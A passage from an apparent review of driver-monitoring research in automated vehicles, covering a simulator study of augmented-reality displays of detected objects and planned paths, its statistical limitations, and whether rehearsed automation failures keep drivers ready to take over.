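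There seem to be few direct tests of whether explaining a takeover to drivers changes where they look afterward. A test would need to compare drivers who were told the cause with drivers who were not, then have both groups drive through the same kind of place again. It would also need some unrelated hazards, because an explanation that makes drivers watch the lane edges might make them slower to notice a car braking ahead.

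### Displays of what the car sees and plans

Wang and colleagues tested the forward-looking alternative. Forty-eight drivers in a moving simulator each experienced six silent failures on a city route. Each time, the car headed toward a hazard, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, without asking the driver to take over.

One group of drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second saw a green line showing the path the car planned to take, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The graphics appeared to lie on the road ahead. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. When the automation failed, the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran into the hazard, so drivers had to notice that the graphics did not match the road.

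Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw no graphics. Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and showing both displays raised it by about 21, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Awareness was lower with both displays than with the boxes alone, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

Whether the displays helped people take over is less clear. Once the researchers had allowed for awareness, the type of display had no significant effect on success. They therefore looked for an indirect effect, by multiplying the effect of a display on awareness by the effect of awareness on takeover success. For the boxes, this was

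0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

on the model's own scale, which does not translate directly into a percentage of successful takeovers. The direct effect was only 0.009. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays worked by making drivers more aware.

Only the first number in that product comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, so success could have raised their ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with self-ratings.

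The road conditions had larger and clearer effects. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. The article is inconsistent about awareness at night, which is lower in the results but is described as higher in the discussion and interpreted there as extra vigilance. The printed estimate, 0.25 points lower at night, is more reliable.

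After an automation failure, these displays could help or hinder a driver's monitoring. Like other head-up displays, they save the driver from looking down. But a box makes a detected car more conspicuous than an undetected pedestrian, and drivers may come to search for boxes instead of hazards. Showing the planned path also raised trust among people who had experienced repeated failures, and higher trust may lead them to watch less. The experiment did not record gaze and covered only one session.

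### Rehearsed failures

Practising with failures might work where telling drivers about them does not, because drivers would see for themselves what the car does. Practice could teach drivers that failures are common, but they may quickly discount that lesson, since they know that an instructor staged the failures and their own car then drives well for weeks. It could also teach them what a failure looks like and what to do about it, which they could still remember when they had stopped expecting one.

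Experiments on automated driving often include a rehearsal but do not test whether it helps. Wang and colleagues gave every participant one practice silent failure before the six they measured. Drivers still failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events with reported results, or about one in seven. One rehearsal on the same day therefore does not guarantee a response, but the study had no unrehearsed group to show how much the practice helped.

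Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation and the Munich commuting study come closer to testing whether training keeps people ready for failures after it ends. Varying reliability in the first and frequent system limits in the second seem to have kept people readier. But participants kept encountering problems right up to the test, so it is unclear whether the effect would last once training stopped.

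To find out whether drivers keep watching after failure training ends, researchers would have to let them drive a reliable car for several weeks and then compare them with drivers who had the same amount of practice without failures. Some of the trained drivers could face one of the failures again halfway through, to test whether an occasional refresher is enough.

The choice of failures to rehearse would matter as much as the number. A driver who has rehearsed a lane drift at roadworks may recognise the next one from the fading lane markings. That practice is unlikely to help much when the car holds its lane perfectly but drives towards a stationary object, because the driver has to learn that a steady car can still be about to crash.
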